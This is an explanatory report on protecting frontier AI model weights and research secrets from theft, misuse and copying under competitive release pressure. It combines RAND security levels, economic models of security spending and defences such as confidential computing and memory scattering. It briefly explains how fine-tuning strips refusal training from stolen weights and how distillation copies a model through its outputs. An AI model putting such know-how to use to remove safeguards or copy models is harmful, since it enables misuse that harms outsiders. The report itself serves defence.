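# Security of frontier AI model weights and access under competitive release pressure

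## What developers protect and who attacks

Securing frontier AI models means keeping the most capable AI systems, and the know-how behind them, away from people their developers have not approved. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest current level of capability. Criminals, rival firms and foreign intelligence services all have reasons to want these systems and know-how, which developers have to guard while racing each other to market. Release pressure is the revenue, investment and standing that a developer expects to lose if it releases later than its rivals. This pressure can lead developers to do less security work, which takes money and staff time and some of which slows researchers down. It can also lead them to do more, because a developer loses its lead if a rival steals its model.

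### Model weights

A large language model is stored mostly as a large collection of numbers. Training starts with meaningless numbers and adjusts them step by step until the model predicts text well. Further training teaches it to answer questions, write code or decline certain requests. The resulting numbers are the model weights. To run the model, a computer turns the user's words into numbers, combines them with the weights, and produces a reply one fragment of a word at a time.

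Much of the public thinking on how to guard weights goes back to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, a report for RAND, an American non-profit research organisation. The report starts from the gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated running cost of less than half a cent for about 750 words. Those prices are two years old, but the gap explains the appeal of theft. Someone who has the weights file needs only enough chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the plan for how the weights fit together. Many engineers have to know the architecture, so it is hard to keep secret, and a thief might infer it from the file anyway. A thief can therefore use a stolen copy almost at once, without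 doing any research.

The developer also cannot take back a stolen copy of the weights. Copying leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft for some time. The new holder can duplicate the file on machines the developer cannot see or switch off.

Safeguards offer little protection once a model's weights are stolen. Some operate outside the weights, on the developer's own servers, such as filters that check requests and replies, lists of blocked terms, and staff who investigate suspicious accounts. A thief who runs the model elsewhere leaves these behind. Other safeguards are in the weights, because training has taught the model to refuse requests such as help with a weapon. The thief can undo this by training the model a little further on examples in which it complies. NTIA, the telecommunications agency in the US Department of Commerce, examined the same problem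 in models whose developers publish their weights. It concluded that people with direct access can remove safety features much more easily than they could train a new model, and that outsiders may struggle to monitor such changes unless someone uploads the altered version. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) judged the loss of safeguards far more serious than the loss of the developer's investment, since the developer also loses control over who uses the model and for what.

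### Four kinds of loss

Attackers can steal a developer's model weights, take its research secrets, use a running model without permission, or copy a model through its outputs. These attacks differ considerably in what the attacker gains and in what the developer can still do afterward.

Someone who steals a model's weights can run and retrain that model immediately, but learns only part of how to build the next one. Research secrets are the training methods, code and findings that would help a rival build a similar model without the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to its report on weights, argues that some of these secrets are worth more than any single model because a rival can apply them to one generation after another. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a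 model's answers steer its training. Anyone who had obtained this method before its publication would have had no model to run, but could have made all their later models more useful. For language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, such advances together halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months.

A secret is worth little, however, to someone who lacks chips, data and skilled engineers, except to sell. It is also harder to guard than weights. The weights of a frontier model can run to terabytes, and defenders can watch for a transfer of that size. A secret may be a few lines of code, as Thiergart pointed out, or a remark overheard at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable a secret is and how easy it is to defend. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the methods that produced them.

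In unauthorised use, someone uses a running model without permission, perhaps with a stolen key or through a colleague's account, but does not take the weights file. They can get answers only while the access lasts, and may still face the developer's filters and monitoring. The developer can close the account but cannot take back the answers. Unauthorised use matters most under restricted release, where a developer offers a model only to vetted users because of what it can do, because even one unauthorised person with a working login defeats the purpose of the vetting.

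An attacker can copy a model through its outputs without breaking in. In unauthorized distillation, a rival sends a model many requests and trains another model on the replies. The rival gets an imitation and still has to pay to train it. Model extraction instead uses the replies to reconstruct weights. A developer that detects either method can stop replying, but the attacker keeps the replies already collected.

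### RAND's attackers and security levels

How much protection a developer needs depends on who is attacking. Nevo and colleagues sorted attack operations by "operational capacity" (OC), meaning the skill, time, money and prior access behind each one. Because the class describes a single operation, a capable hacker group's low-priority job counts as OC2. For each class, they defined a security level (SL) at which a developer could probably withstand such an operation.

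| Attacker class | Rough size of one operation | Level that answers it | A typical measure at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 | Login with more than a password |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 | Weights on servers only, never on laptops |
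| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with smaller means but real access | SL3 | Staff reach the weights only through software that hinders copying |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | SL4 | Hardware that caps how fast data can leave the weight store |
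| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use |

Insiders are in the same class as criminal syndicates because stopping either takes a similar investment, even though the measures only partly overlap. OC5 differs from OC4 in priority as much as in skill. The leading cyber nations can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers the few operations they care about most.

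The levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL4 has also put in place everything from SL1 to SL3. The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, but the assurance is weaker at SL5, where a system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. The 2024 report described SL5 as out of reach for the time being, with no feasible way to protect a model connected to the internet from the most capable states.

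The levels are based on a catalogue of 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories that range from running hostile code to bribery and armed break-in. The catalogue includes a vector if there was a known real case of its use, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts attested to cases that were not public. Experts then rated each vector's chance of success for each class of attacker, in bands of 20 percentage points from 1 (up to 20 percent) to 5 (more than 80 percent). Some of the scores are shown below.

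| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking staff into giving access) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using a software flaw unknown to its maker | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Digital access to a network with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
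| Model distillation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Model extraction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These numbers describe how likely one attempt is to succeed when the most able attacker in the class targets an average technology company at SL1. An attempt succeeds if it helps the attacker towards the weights, which may be only one of many steps needed, so the numbers are not the odds that someone steals the weights. Where a vector targets a particular defence, the experts assumed that the company had that defence. If ten attackers try independently and each has a 10 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 percent, so even a score of 1 does not mean the risk is negligible.

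A measure against an attack vector belongs to the lowest security level whose attacker scores above 1 on that vector. Bribery therefore becomes a concern at SL3, and planted employees at SL4. The paper counts eight vectors that only OC4 or OC5 attackers could use, but its table has nine and its summary mentions about a dozen, which suggests that its figures are imprecise.

The scores can hardly be more than rough estimates, because the whole scheme rests on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people, 14 of them staff of frontier AI companies, and then revised the scores with the experts over several rounds and in workshops. Each score approximates the centre of opinion, and most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed in principle about the top of the scale. Some held that the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others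 held that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Most agreed that the AI-specific vectors, including distillation and extraction, were very uncertain and might change fast, so the low scores for copying through outputs deserve little weight today. If the ratings are wrong, they are probably too low, since many of the national security experts said that the public never hears of most of the advanced state attacks they know of.

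RAND also called its lists of measures "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". A developer can implement every measure listed for SL3 and still have an OC3 attacker steal a forgotten copy of the weights. The 2024 scheme covers only weights, not the misuse of legitimate access to a model or the theft of code or training data.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since filled part of the gap. They drew on 20 experts, kept the five attacker classes, and described 44 attack vectors and a separate set of five security levels for research secrets. The added vectors include questioning staff in casual conversation and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts rated several vectors, such as exposed passwords and leaks by former employees, as feasible even for amateurs. A developer may reasonably be at level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its secrets, so an announced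 level such as "SL3" means little unless the developer names the asset. Neither scheme sets levels for unauthorised use.

### How access widens from training to sale

A model faces different risks at different stages. RAND distinguished five environments in which developers must protect weights: training, research, internal use, public access over the internet, and installation at another organisation. Limited testing by outsiders, which RAND does not list separately, usually falls between internal use and sale.

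While a model is in training, the people closest to it are the engineers who run the job, the data centre staff (who may work for a cloud provider), and the suppliers of the hardware and software. Training jobs save the weights at intervals, so an attacker could steal a partly trained model well before the job ends. The methods are exposed even earlier, since they are written in code and known to the people who devised them.

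Researchers adjust the finished weights and run experiments on them, and some of this work requires closer access than an ordinary user needs. Some experts interviewed by RAND thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Thiergart reported in May 2025 that researchers' laptops sometimes still held weights, contrary to the SL2 measure in the table above, though she expected the practice to decline.

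Once a model is in internal use, employees across the company work with it. Most of them only need to send it prompts and have no reason to access the weights file. Staff who exceed their permissions, or an intruder with a staff login, could now use the model without authorisation. Internal use also creates a less obvious risk to research secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal AI assistant that can read the company's code may pass restricted findings to employees who are not cleared to see them.

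In limited testing, the developer gives selected outsiders, such as safety evaluators, government testers or early customers, access to the model. They normally send requests over a network and don't hold the weights. But the developer must also worry about the security of their accounts, devices and contractors, which it doesn't directly control.

When a developer sells access to a model publicly, anyone who can pay can use it. This makes it practical to copy the model through its outputs on a large scale, especially if the developer also reports the probability of each possible next word fragment, which tells a copier more than the text alone. Some developers let customers train a version of the model on their own data, which gives attackers another way in that developers must guard. The servers that answer the public must hold the weights and stay connected, an arrangement that SL5 cannot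 yet accommodate. If the developer lets another organisation run the model on that organisation's machines, a copy of the weights leaves the developer's premises.

A release date affects this sequence mainly through lead times. Nevo and colleagues judged that developers could complete most of the urgent measures within about a year if they prioritised them. These include cutting the number of people with access, hardening the interfaces to the weights, and hiring outside teams to attempt a realistic break-in. The same researchers estimated that the measures needed to stop the most capable states would take perhaps five years. Suppose a developer finishes training in January and wants to sell in April. Any measure that takes a year will not be ready unless the developer began it the previous spring. Otherwise, the company can release without it, wait, or sell to fewer people. Some SL4 measures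 may change the layout of data centres, so developers should decide on them before construction.

The three months between January and April are especially tight for work that needs the finished model and the real serving system, which includes testing the public interface, staging a break-in, and fixing whatever the testers find. A fixed release date tends to cut into the repairs first, because they come last. Postponing the release allows more time for this work and delays the risks that come with customers. It does less to protect the weights and research secrets unless the developer spends the extra months on securing them, because they can be stolen from the training stage on, whatever the release date.

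## Why competition can reduce security spending

A developer that drops security work to meet a release date may be careless, or it may have decided that the work is not worth its cost. Economists have a standard model of how much a company should spend to protect its information. Adding one term to the model shows how a race to release changes that amount.

### What a company would spend for its own sake

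*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) treats security like any other purchase. A company holds valuable information, and without further protection an attack on it would succeed with probability v. Spending z on security lowers that probability to S(z), and each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. A successful attack costs the company L. The paper also multiplies L by the probability that an attack occurs, but this section omits that factor because frontier developers can assume they will be attacked.

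The simplest formula they used for the chance of a breach is

S(z) = v / (1 + az)

where a measures how much protection a dollar buys. The company picks the z that makes the sum of its expected loss and its spending, S(z)L + z, as small as possible.

Everything in this model happens at one moment, so Gordon and Loeb left out any advantage from moving first. A simple extension puts it back. Suppose that each dollar of security also holds up a release, and that the delay costs the company d dollars. The company now minimises S(z)L + (1 + d)z. It should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly what that dollar costs, delay included:

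avL / (1 + az)² = 1 + d

Solving for z gives the best level of spending:

z* = (√(avL / (1 + d)) − 1) / a

If avL is no greater than 1 + d, even the first dollar costs more than it saves, so the company spends nothing. Otherwise, it spends until the chance of a breach falls to √(v(1 + d) / (aL)), so making security four times as expensive doubles that chance.

The next table uses invented numbers. In it, v is 0.10 and a is 0.01 per $1 million, so the first $100 million of spending halves the risk.

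| Case | Loss counted (L) | Delay cost per dollar (d) | Spending (z*) | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay cost | $10bn | 0 | $216m | 3.2% |
| Security delays the release | $10bn | 3 | $58m | 6.3% |
| Company bears society's whole loss | $100bn | 0 | $900m | 1.0% |

The first and second cases differ only in the cost of delay. The attackers, the defences and the value of the model stay the same. The higher cost of delay leads the company to cut its security spending by almost three quarters, which makes a thief twice as likely to succeed. Counting delay, security still costs the company $232 million, slightly more than before, but only a quarter of that is spent on protection. If d reached 9, the company would spend nothing on security and the risk would stay at 10 percent.

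Even a short delay can cost three dollars for every dollar spent on security. At that rate, the original $216 million programme would cost about $650 million in delay, which a company that loses $500 million for every week it releases late would lose in about nine days.

In practice, d differs from one measure to another. Giving staff better login devices hardly slows anyone down, while making researchers wait for approval before they touch the weights slows every experiment. A company in a hurry would therefore keep the measures that only cost money and drop those that slow its work. The largest developers probably don't lack money. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, notes that OpenAI's funding round in March of that year valued the company at $852 billion. It also argues that proposals for stronger security will fail if they ignore the expense of putting them in place and the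 effect on the people who would have to work under them.

The amounts depend on the formula for S(z). With the one used here, the company never spends more than 25 percent of the loss it would expect without protection. Gordon and Loeb found a ceiling of about 37 percent for two broader families of formulas. *Dangerous Games* (Fedele and Roner, 2020), a survey of such models, reports that other researchers found formulas under which spending exceeds that ceiling. If enough money can remove the risk entirely, it can make sense to spend nearly the whole expected loss. The effect of delay depends less on the formula, because a higher d lowers spending under any formula with diminishing returns.

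Frontier developers cannot buy some security measures, such as a completely isolated network, a little at a time. Gordon and Loeb assumed that companies could increase security investment gradually, but noted that a large enough fixed cost would stop the investment altogether. Fedele and Roner describe a 2003 model in which a company that cannot reverse an investment, and does not know how often attackers will strike, may do better to wait until a breach resolves that uncertainty. Waiting is a poor strategy for measures that take years to build.

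The second result applies mainly to research secrets. In one of Gordon and Loeb's two families of formulas, information that is already very exposed costs so much to protect that the company should not try. With one set of numbers, the company spends nothing if the initial chance of a breach is below about 10 percent or above about 70 percent. Their example is a company's plan to sell one of its businesses, when so many people know about the plan that monitoring them all would cost too much. A training method known to hundreds of researchers may be a similar case, but a weights file on a few servers is not. Adding a delay cost narrows the range of secrets worth protecting.

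### Losses that fall on others

In the third case in the table, a theft causes $100 billion of damage, of which the developer bears $10 billion. The rest falls on other people, such as victims of cyberattacks carried out with the stolen model. A developer that had to pay for the full $100 billion would spend $900 million on security and reduce the chance of a breach to 1 percent.

Raising security spending from $216 million to $900 million costs $684 million and reduces society's expected loss by about $2.2 billion. But the developer's own expected loss falls by only $216 million, so it will not pay for the improvement. A company with no rivals would make the same choice. Competition reduces spending further. A developer with a delay cost of 3 spends $58 million, which leaves society with an expected loss of more than $6 billion.

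Delay hurts the developer more than it hurts society, because many of the customers the developer loses still get a model from a rival. Even if the full delay cost of 3 counted as a loss to society, the best level of security spending for society would be $400 million, about seven times what the developer chooses.

Gordon and Loeb did not intend their model to cover catastrophic losses or national assets, so the $100 billion figure goes beyond its intended use. They also assumed a company that cares only about average outcomes, and noted that a more cautious decision maker would spend more. But a real company also has a reason to spend less, because it cannot lose more than it is worth, however large the total damage.

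How much of the loss falls on others depends on the type of attack. When a rival distils a model, the imitation competes for the developer's customers, so the developer has a strong commercial reason to stop it. When an intruder uses a restricted model to attack a hospital, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the damage, and the developer may lose little revenue. Stolen weights can cause both kinds of damage. A developer that considers only its own losses would therefore tend to do too little about unauthorised use in particular.

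Developers can also rely too much on one another for security. In the models that Fedele and Roner survey, companies on a shared computer network each benefit from what the others spend. If half of every company's effort also protects the rest, each of five companies spends only a third of what it would spend alone. Frontier developers mostly run separate systems, though some share cloud providers and software suppliers. They may also hold the same research secrets, and one company's extra effort to protect a secret achieves little if thieves can take it from a more careless company.

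### The race model

Unlike the company in Gordon and Loeb's model, the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) react to one another. These n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

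A team that wins with a working AI gets a payoff of 1, and a team that loses to a working AI gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster gives every team 0. Teams do not mind who wins when e = 0, but losing is as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to the team, so its expected gain is εse/µ. But lower safety also raises the risk of disaster by ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway. Those cases have probability 1/n, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en). All the teams settle at that safety level, or at complete safety if µ is at least en.

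Armstrong and colleagues also analyzed two other cases, one where each team knows only its own capability and one where all capabilities are public. The table below uses their formulas with µ = 1, which means that dropping every precaution helps a team as much as going from the lowest capability to the highest.

| Chance of a disaster | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
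|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team knows any capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Each team knows its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| All capabilities are public | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Throughout the table, a disaster is more likely when there are more teams. With five teams, each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by cutting corners and just as much to gain. Lower enmity makes the race safer because teams mind losing less.

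Teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak will take more risks to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will cut its precautions to stay ahead. At lower enmity, the table shows less risk when capabilities are public than when each team knows only its own, but this order can reverse if capability matters more. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 4, the chance of a disaster is zero when no team knows any capabilities, 8 percent when each knows its own and 23 percent when all are public.

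However, adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that situation, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many competitors.

Armstrong and colleagues' model describes accidents with a team's own AI, so it fits theft imperfectly. In the model, the winner loses everything in a disaster, while much of the harm from a stolen AI model falls on outsiders. A real developer therefore has less reason to be careful than a team in the model. Only the winner's precautions affect the risk in the model, but a thief can steal a very capable AI model from the company in second place. The model also leaves out a reason to be more careful, which is that a developer with weak security may lose the capability that kept it ahead to its rivals. Finally, the race happens only once, while real developers release one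 AI model after another and can change their security between releases.

A developer deciding how much to spend on security weighs a slightly better chance of being first against a slightly higher security risk. Being slightly faster is more valuable when rivals are close.

### Security that rivals cannot see

The delay cost d depends on what other developers do. If all of them took the same extra weeks for security, none would fall behind and d would be close to zero. With the invented numbers above, each would then spend $216 million on security instead of $58 million, but its total expected cost, including breaches, security and delay, would fall from about $865 million to $532 million.

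An agreement among developers to do this security work would be hard to keep. A developer that quietly skipped the work could release before its rivals, and they would struggle to tell, because security is difficult to check from outside. Outsiders can try a released model, but they cannot see how many of the developer's employees could copy its weights. A developer that published its defences in detail to reassure rivals would also help attackers. A record with no known thefts is weak evidence of good security, since the company may have been lucky or failed to notice a theft.

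Even a developer willing to spend more on security if its competitors did has no good way of knowing whether they do. Some developers' published safety policies include competitor clauses, which let their safeguards depend on what rivals do. Developers know a good deal about each other's capabilities, and in most versions of Armstrong and colleagues' model this knowledge makes the race more dangerous. But they know little about each other's security, which they would need to know to slow down together.

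A truce that held would remove only the delay cost. Each developer would raise its security spending from $58 million to $216 million, still far short of the $900 million that would be best for society.

Fedele and Roner describe a model by Nagurney and Nagurney in which buyers can judge the average security of a market but not the security of any one company. In this model, each company has less reason to invest in security as the number of companies grows, because buyers cannot tell which companies are investing.

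Evidence from hospitals also suggests that competition can weaken security. *Is Patient Data Better Protected in Competitive Healthcare Markets?* (Gaynor, Hydari and Telang, 2012) compared about 380 areas of the United States, using roughly 200 data breaches that hospitals there reported between 2006 and 2011. It measured competition with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage market shares, which is 10,000 when there is a single hospital group and low when there are many competitors. An increase of 100 points was associated with about 5 percent fewer breaches. By the paper's estimate, an area with four equal competitors would have about a quarter fewer breaches than one with five.

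Gaynor and colleagues had expected that theory alone could not settle whether competition strengthens or weakens security, because companies might try to outdo each other on it or might save money on something customers do not notice. They suggested that hospitals in competitive areas had moved money from data protection to things patients can see. The study shows that competition and weak security can occur together in a real market, but it compares different places rather than tracking changes in competition within one place, so some other difference between the areas may explain part of the result. It also counts only reported breaches, and hospitals do not race each other to release a product.

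### How competition can increase security

Competition can also raise L, the loss that the developer itself would suffer. The formula for z* depends on L and d only through the ratio L/(1 + d), so a race increases security spending whenever it raises L by a larger factor than it raises 1 + d, the full cost of a dollar of security. In the example, a delay cost of 3 makes security four times as expensive. If the race also raised L from $10 billion to more than $40 billion, the company would spend more on security than it did without the race.

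L rises most directly because theft can destroy a lead. A developer with the best model can charge more for it and attract more investment, and a rival with the weights could close the gap almost at once. The size of the loss depends on who steals the weights. A criminal gang that uses the model for fraud does not compete for the developer's customers, but a rival company or a state that passes the model to its own industry may.

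The loss from theft also depends on how long the developer's lead would have lasted. If several developers are within three months of each other, stolen weights save a rival three months at most. Fierce competition makes staying ahead more valuable, but it also shortens leads, so a theft takes away less. Research secrets keep their value for longer than weights do.

Developers also invest in security to keep and win customers. In Fedele and Roner's own model, customers leave a company that suffers a breach for a rival that does not. With total market revenue of 100 units, a company without rivals spends 9 units on security. Two competitors spend about 6.5 each, so each is less secure than the single company, but together they spend more. If the two companies set their spending jointly, they would spend only 3.6 each, because they would no longer be trying to take each other's customers.

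Economists would call the extra spending wasteful for the two companies, but it may benefit everyone else. Fedele and Roner report that in an earlier model of this kind, companies provided too little security once customers' interests were given enough weight.

In other models that Fedele and Roner describe, companies invest more in security when customers can switch more easily, and less when they have many loyal customers. Unlike ordinary users, large companies and governments can demand evidence of security before they sign a contract, which partly solves the problem that customers can't see how secure a company is. But corporate customers worry mainly about their own data. Some of the measures they ask for, such as better logins and monitoring, also protect the model weights, while others do nothing to stop an AI company's employee from copying them. A government that uses a model for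 defence has more reason to ask about the security of the weights.

A breach can also delay a release, since the developer may have to stop work, find out what the intruder reached and rebuild its systems. Release pressure therefore raises the cost of a breach as well as the cost of security. If a breach stops work for eight weeks and each week costs $500 million, L rises by $4 billion. With a delay cost of 3, the company would then raise its spending from $58 million to $87 million, and the chance of a breach would fall from 6.3 to 5.3 percent. That spending is still well below the $216 million it would choose without release pressure. The effect depends on the developer noticing the theft, as does any punishment by customers.

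Fedele and Roner describe a model by Acemoglu and colleagues in which attackers check how well each company is protected before choosing a target. Each company then has a reason to be better protected than the others, so that attackers go elsewhere, and companies can spend more on security than is best for them as a group. This could happen among frontier developers only if attackers could compare their defences and would accept any of several similar models. An attacker that wants one particular model is harder to divert.

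### When each effect wins

Competition is most likely to increase security at a developer that has a long lead, a rival that could use what it stole, and large customers who check security before they buy and can switch to another supplier. An increase is also more likely if the developer would notice a theft and if the safeguards it lacks would cost mainly money. A developer is likely to put speed ahead of security if its rivals are close behind or just ahead, its missing safeguards would slow its researchers, and the theft of its model would mostly harm other people.

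Both situations can exist in the same race. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the leader would lose $40 billion from a theft and has a delay cost of 1, while a follower trying to catch up would lose $5 billion and has a delay cost of 4. If v and a are as before, the leader spends about $350 million and has a 2.2 percent chance of a breach. The follower spends nothing more, and its chance stays at 10 percent. If the follower's model is nearly as capable as the leader's, a thief would have good reason to target the follower first.

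A single company's incentive to spend on security can also change over time. In the last weeks before a release, each day of delay is expensive, and the company gains little from security measures that will not be ready until later. Once the model is on sale, the same work may not delay anything, and the company has more customers to lose. A developer could therefore neglect security before every release and invest heavily afterward, even if its managers care about theft just as much throughout.

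## Protecting the model weights

Developers protect model weights in layers, because any single measure leaves some way to steal them. Some layers mainly cost money, while others slow down experiments or tie up chips that could be serving customers.

### Fewer copies and fewer people

Weights tend to spread because training jobs save them repeatedly and researchers copy them to try out ideas. RAND recommends gathering all copies on a few monitored systems with controlled access, and treats this as a precondition for many other measures, since securing one store doesn't protect copies kept elsewhere. From SL3 upward, the store also runs on dedicated machines. Central storage prevents thefts from lost laptops and forgotten test servers, but it requires researchers to run their experiments on shared machines where the weights are kept.

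Developers can also store weights separately from code. OpenAI keeps most of its code in one large repository, which worried some of its employees. The company says the repository contains no weights, according to the UA.News article *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years*, but its statement is the only evidence available to outsiders.

A popular model exists in many working copies even if the developer stores only one file, because the chips that run the model must hold it in memory. Suppose a model has a trillion one-byte weights, or 1 terabyte (TB), and each copy is spread across 20 chips. A service with 100,000 chips has 5,000 copies in use. The developer cannot reduce that number without serving fewer customers.

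The next layer restricts which people and programs can reach the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a set of draft rules for withstanding the most capable states, would allow only approved programs to run on machines that hold the weights. The developer would have to test and cryptographically sign each program first, and nobody could write and run code there interactively. An intruder who reached such a machine could not just start a copying tool, but might still exploit a flaw in an approved program. Researchers could no longer change a line of code and see the result a minute later, as they do in much of their work.

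Sensitive operations, such as moving the weights, can also require approval from two people. Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person's part works alone. The rule stops a lone insider and an outsider with one stolen login. If one employee in 100 would help a thief, about one random pair in 10,000 would consist of two such people. But a thief doesn't recruit at random, and may trick the second person into approving a request that looks routine. Rotating the pairs makes collusion harder. Waiting for a second approval causes delays, which matter most when something breaks and staff need to act at once.

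### Encryption in storage and in use

Encryption makes weights useless to a thief who steals a disk or taps the line between two data centres, unless the thief also gets the key. Ordinary encryption does not protect the weights while the model is running, because the chips have to calculate with the unencrypted numbers.

Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. The hardware keeps the weights in memory that the rest of the machine cannot read, even if an intruder controls the operating system. In the design that Thiergart and colleagues describe, the manufacturer builds a secret identity key into each AI chip. When the chip starts, it records which firmware (its built-in software) it has loaded and signs the record. The developer's system checks the signature before sending the chip anything sensitive, so an impostor or altered chip receives none of it. A genuine chip blocks the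 host computer from the protected memory, decrypts the weights there, and encrypts whatever it sends out.

The experts RAND interviewed agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the next big step, though in mid-2024 the technology was not ready for production. Two years later, the field still had work to do on it. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what the field should work on, and confidential computing for weights, code and data ranked fourth in importance. Some of the paper's authors disclose that they work for or part-own companies that sell AI security services.

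Current chips fall short of what SL5 needs. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a protected area in the host's main processor to isolate memory and check code. They also note that vendors do not claim their commercial designs can withstand physical attack. An intruder who controls the host might also run approved operations in an order that leaks data, even if each is harmless alone.

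Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, add that the weights sit unencrypted in the chip's main memory, protected only by access rules. In a service that runs on many machines, a single machine without the feature breaks the protection. They cite earlier measurements of roughly 10 to 20 percent added delay. If throughput fell correspondingly, the service with 100,000 chips would need another 10,000 to 20,000 to handle the same traffic. A company that is short of chips would lose sales as a result.

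### Scattering the weights in memory

CloakLM is defensive software for developers who run models in someone else's data centre. Jain and colleagues consider attacks from three sources: another customer's machine, another customer's chip on the same fast internal network, and a person who can attach equipment to the server. Any of these might capture raw data from a chip's memory or its connection to the host. That data would normally be enough to recover the weights, because serving software places them in long unbroken blocks and loads the layers in order.

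CloakLM loads the model's layers in a random order, scatters their pieces across the chip's memory, and fills the connection with meaningless traffic to slow down anyone copying the weights through it. The serving software keeps a map of where each piece is, so the model works as before.

The tests used three openly available models with 8, 14 and 30 billion weights. In the two cases measured, the share of the weights' address ranges stored in unbroken blocks fell from more than 90 percent to less than 3 percent. Without the defence, Jain and colleagues rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes (GB) of a model from captured memory in about eight hours. With it, they could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in that time. The extra traffic increased the time to copy 48 GB from about 45 seconds to more than 8 minutes.

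The measured overhead was small. Jain and colleagues found no measurable slowdown in producing replies. Loading took 9 seconds longer for the smallest model and 36 seconds longer for the largest, and each memory reshuffle took about 1.5 seconds per chip. Performance stayed stable when they reshuffled once every 1,500 steps and fell when they reshuffled more often.

These results show that scattering defeats the particular attacks Jain and colleagues tried. For the attack on the connection, they simulated the spying equipment and used a small image classifier rather than a language model. In the memory test, the attacker tried different orders of the pieces until the model gave a known correct answer, and a better method might need far fewer attempts. The defence also assumes that the host is trustworthy, because an intruder who controls the host can read the map. This is the kind of intruder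 that frontier developers are usually thought to face. Jain and colleagues fairly claim only to make theft harder. CloakLM may suit a developer that cannot get confidential computing on rented machines, but it does not replace confidential computing.

### Narrow interfaces and egress limits

A narrow interface lets staff use the weights without being able to read them. A researcher might send a request to test the model or train it further, and get back a score or a reply. The program that handles the request should offer only simple operations and contain as little outside code as possible, since any extra function may contain a flaw. At SL4, RAND recommends moving this control into special hardware, because it no longer trusts software at critical points.

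Narrow interfaces ease the dispute over how many people should have access. If 500 people can query a model but only ten can copy it, the developer gets much of the security of a small team without stopping everyone else's work. But people who study how a model works internally need to examine its weights and intermediate calculations, so Thiergart and colleagues put that work inside the protected area, under its stricter rules. An interface also cannot prevent someone from using the model's replies to copy it.

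An egress limit is a cap on how much data may leave a protected network in a given time. It slows theft even if every other digital defence has failed, because weights are large. At 10 GB a day, stealing a 1 TB model takes 100 days, which gives the developer time to notice. Compressing the file by half would reduce this to 50 days.

Selling access to the model undermines this calculation. A billion tokens (word fragments) take up about 4 GB, so a service that produces a trillion tokens a day sends out about 4 TB, four times the size of the weights. A cap on the service's total outgoing data has to allow at least that much. A thief who used 1 percent of the permitted traffic could move 40 GB a day and finish copying the weights in 25 days.

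Separate caps on smaller parts of the service work better. If 5,000 working copies share the daily output equally, each produces 0.8 GB. With a cap of 1 GB a day per copy, a thief who controls the machines for one copy needs 1,000 days to steal the weights. A thief who controls the machines for 100 copies needs only ten days, so the caps help only if a break-in at one group of machines doesn't spread to the others.

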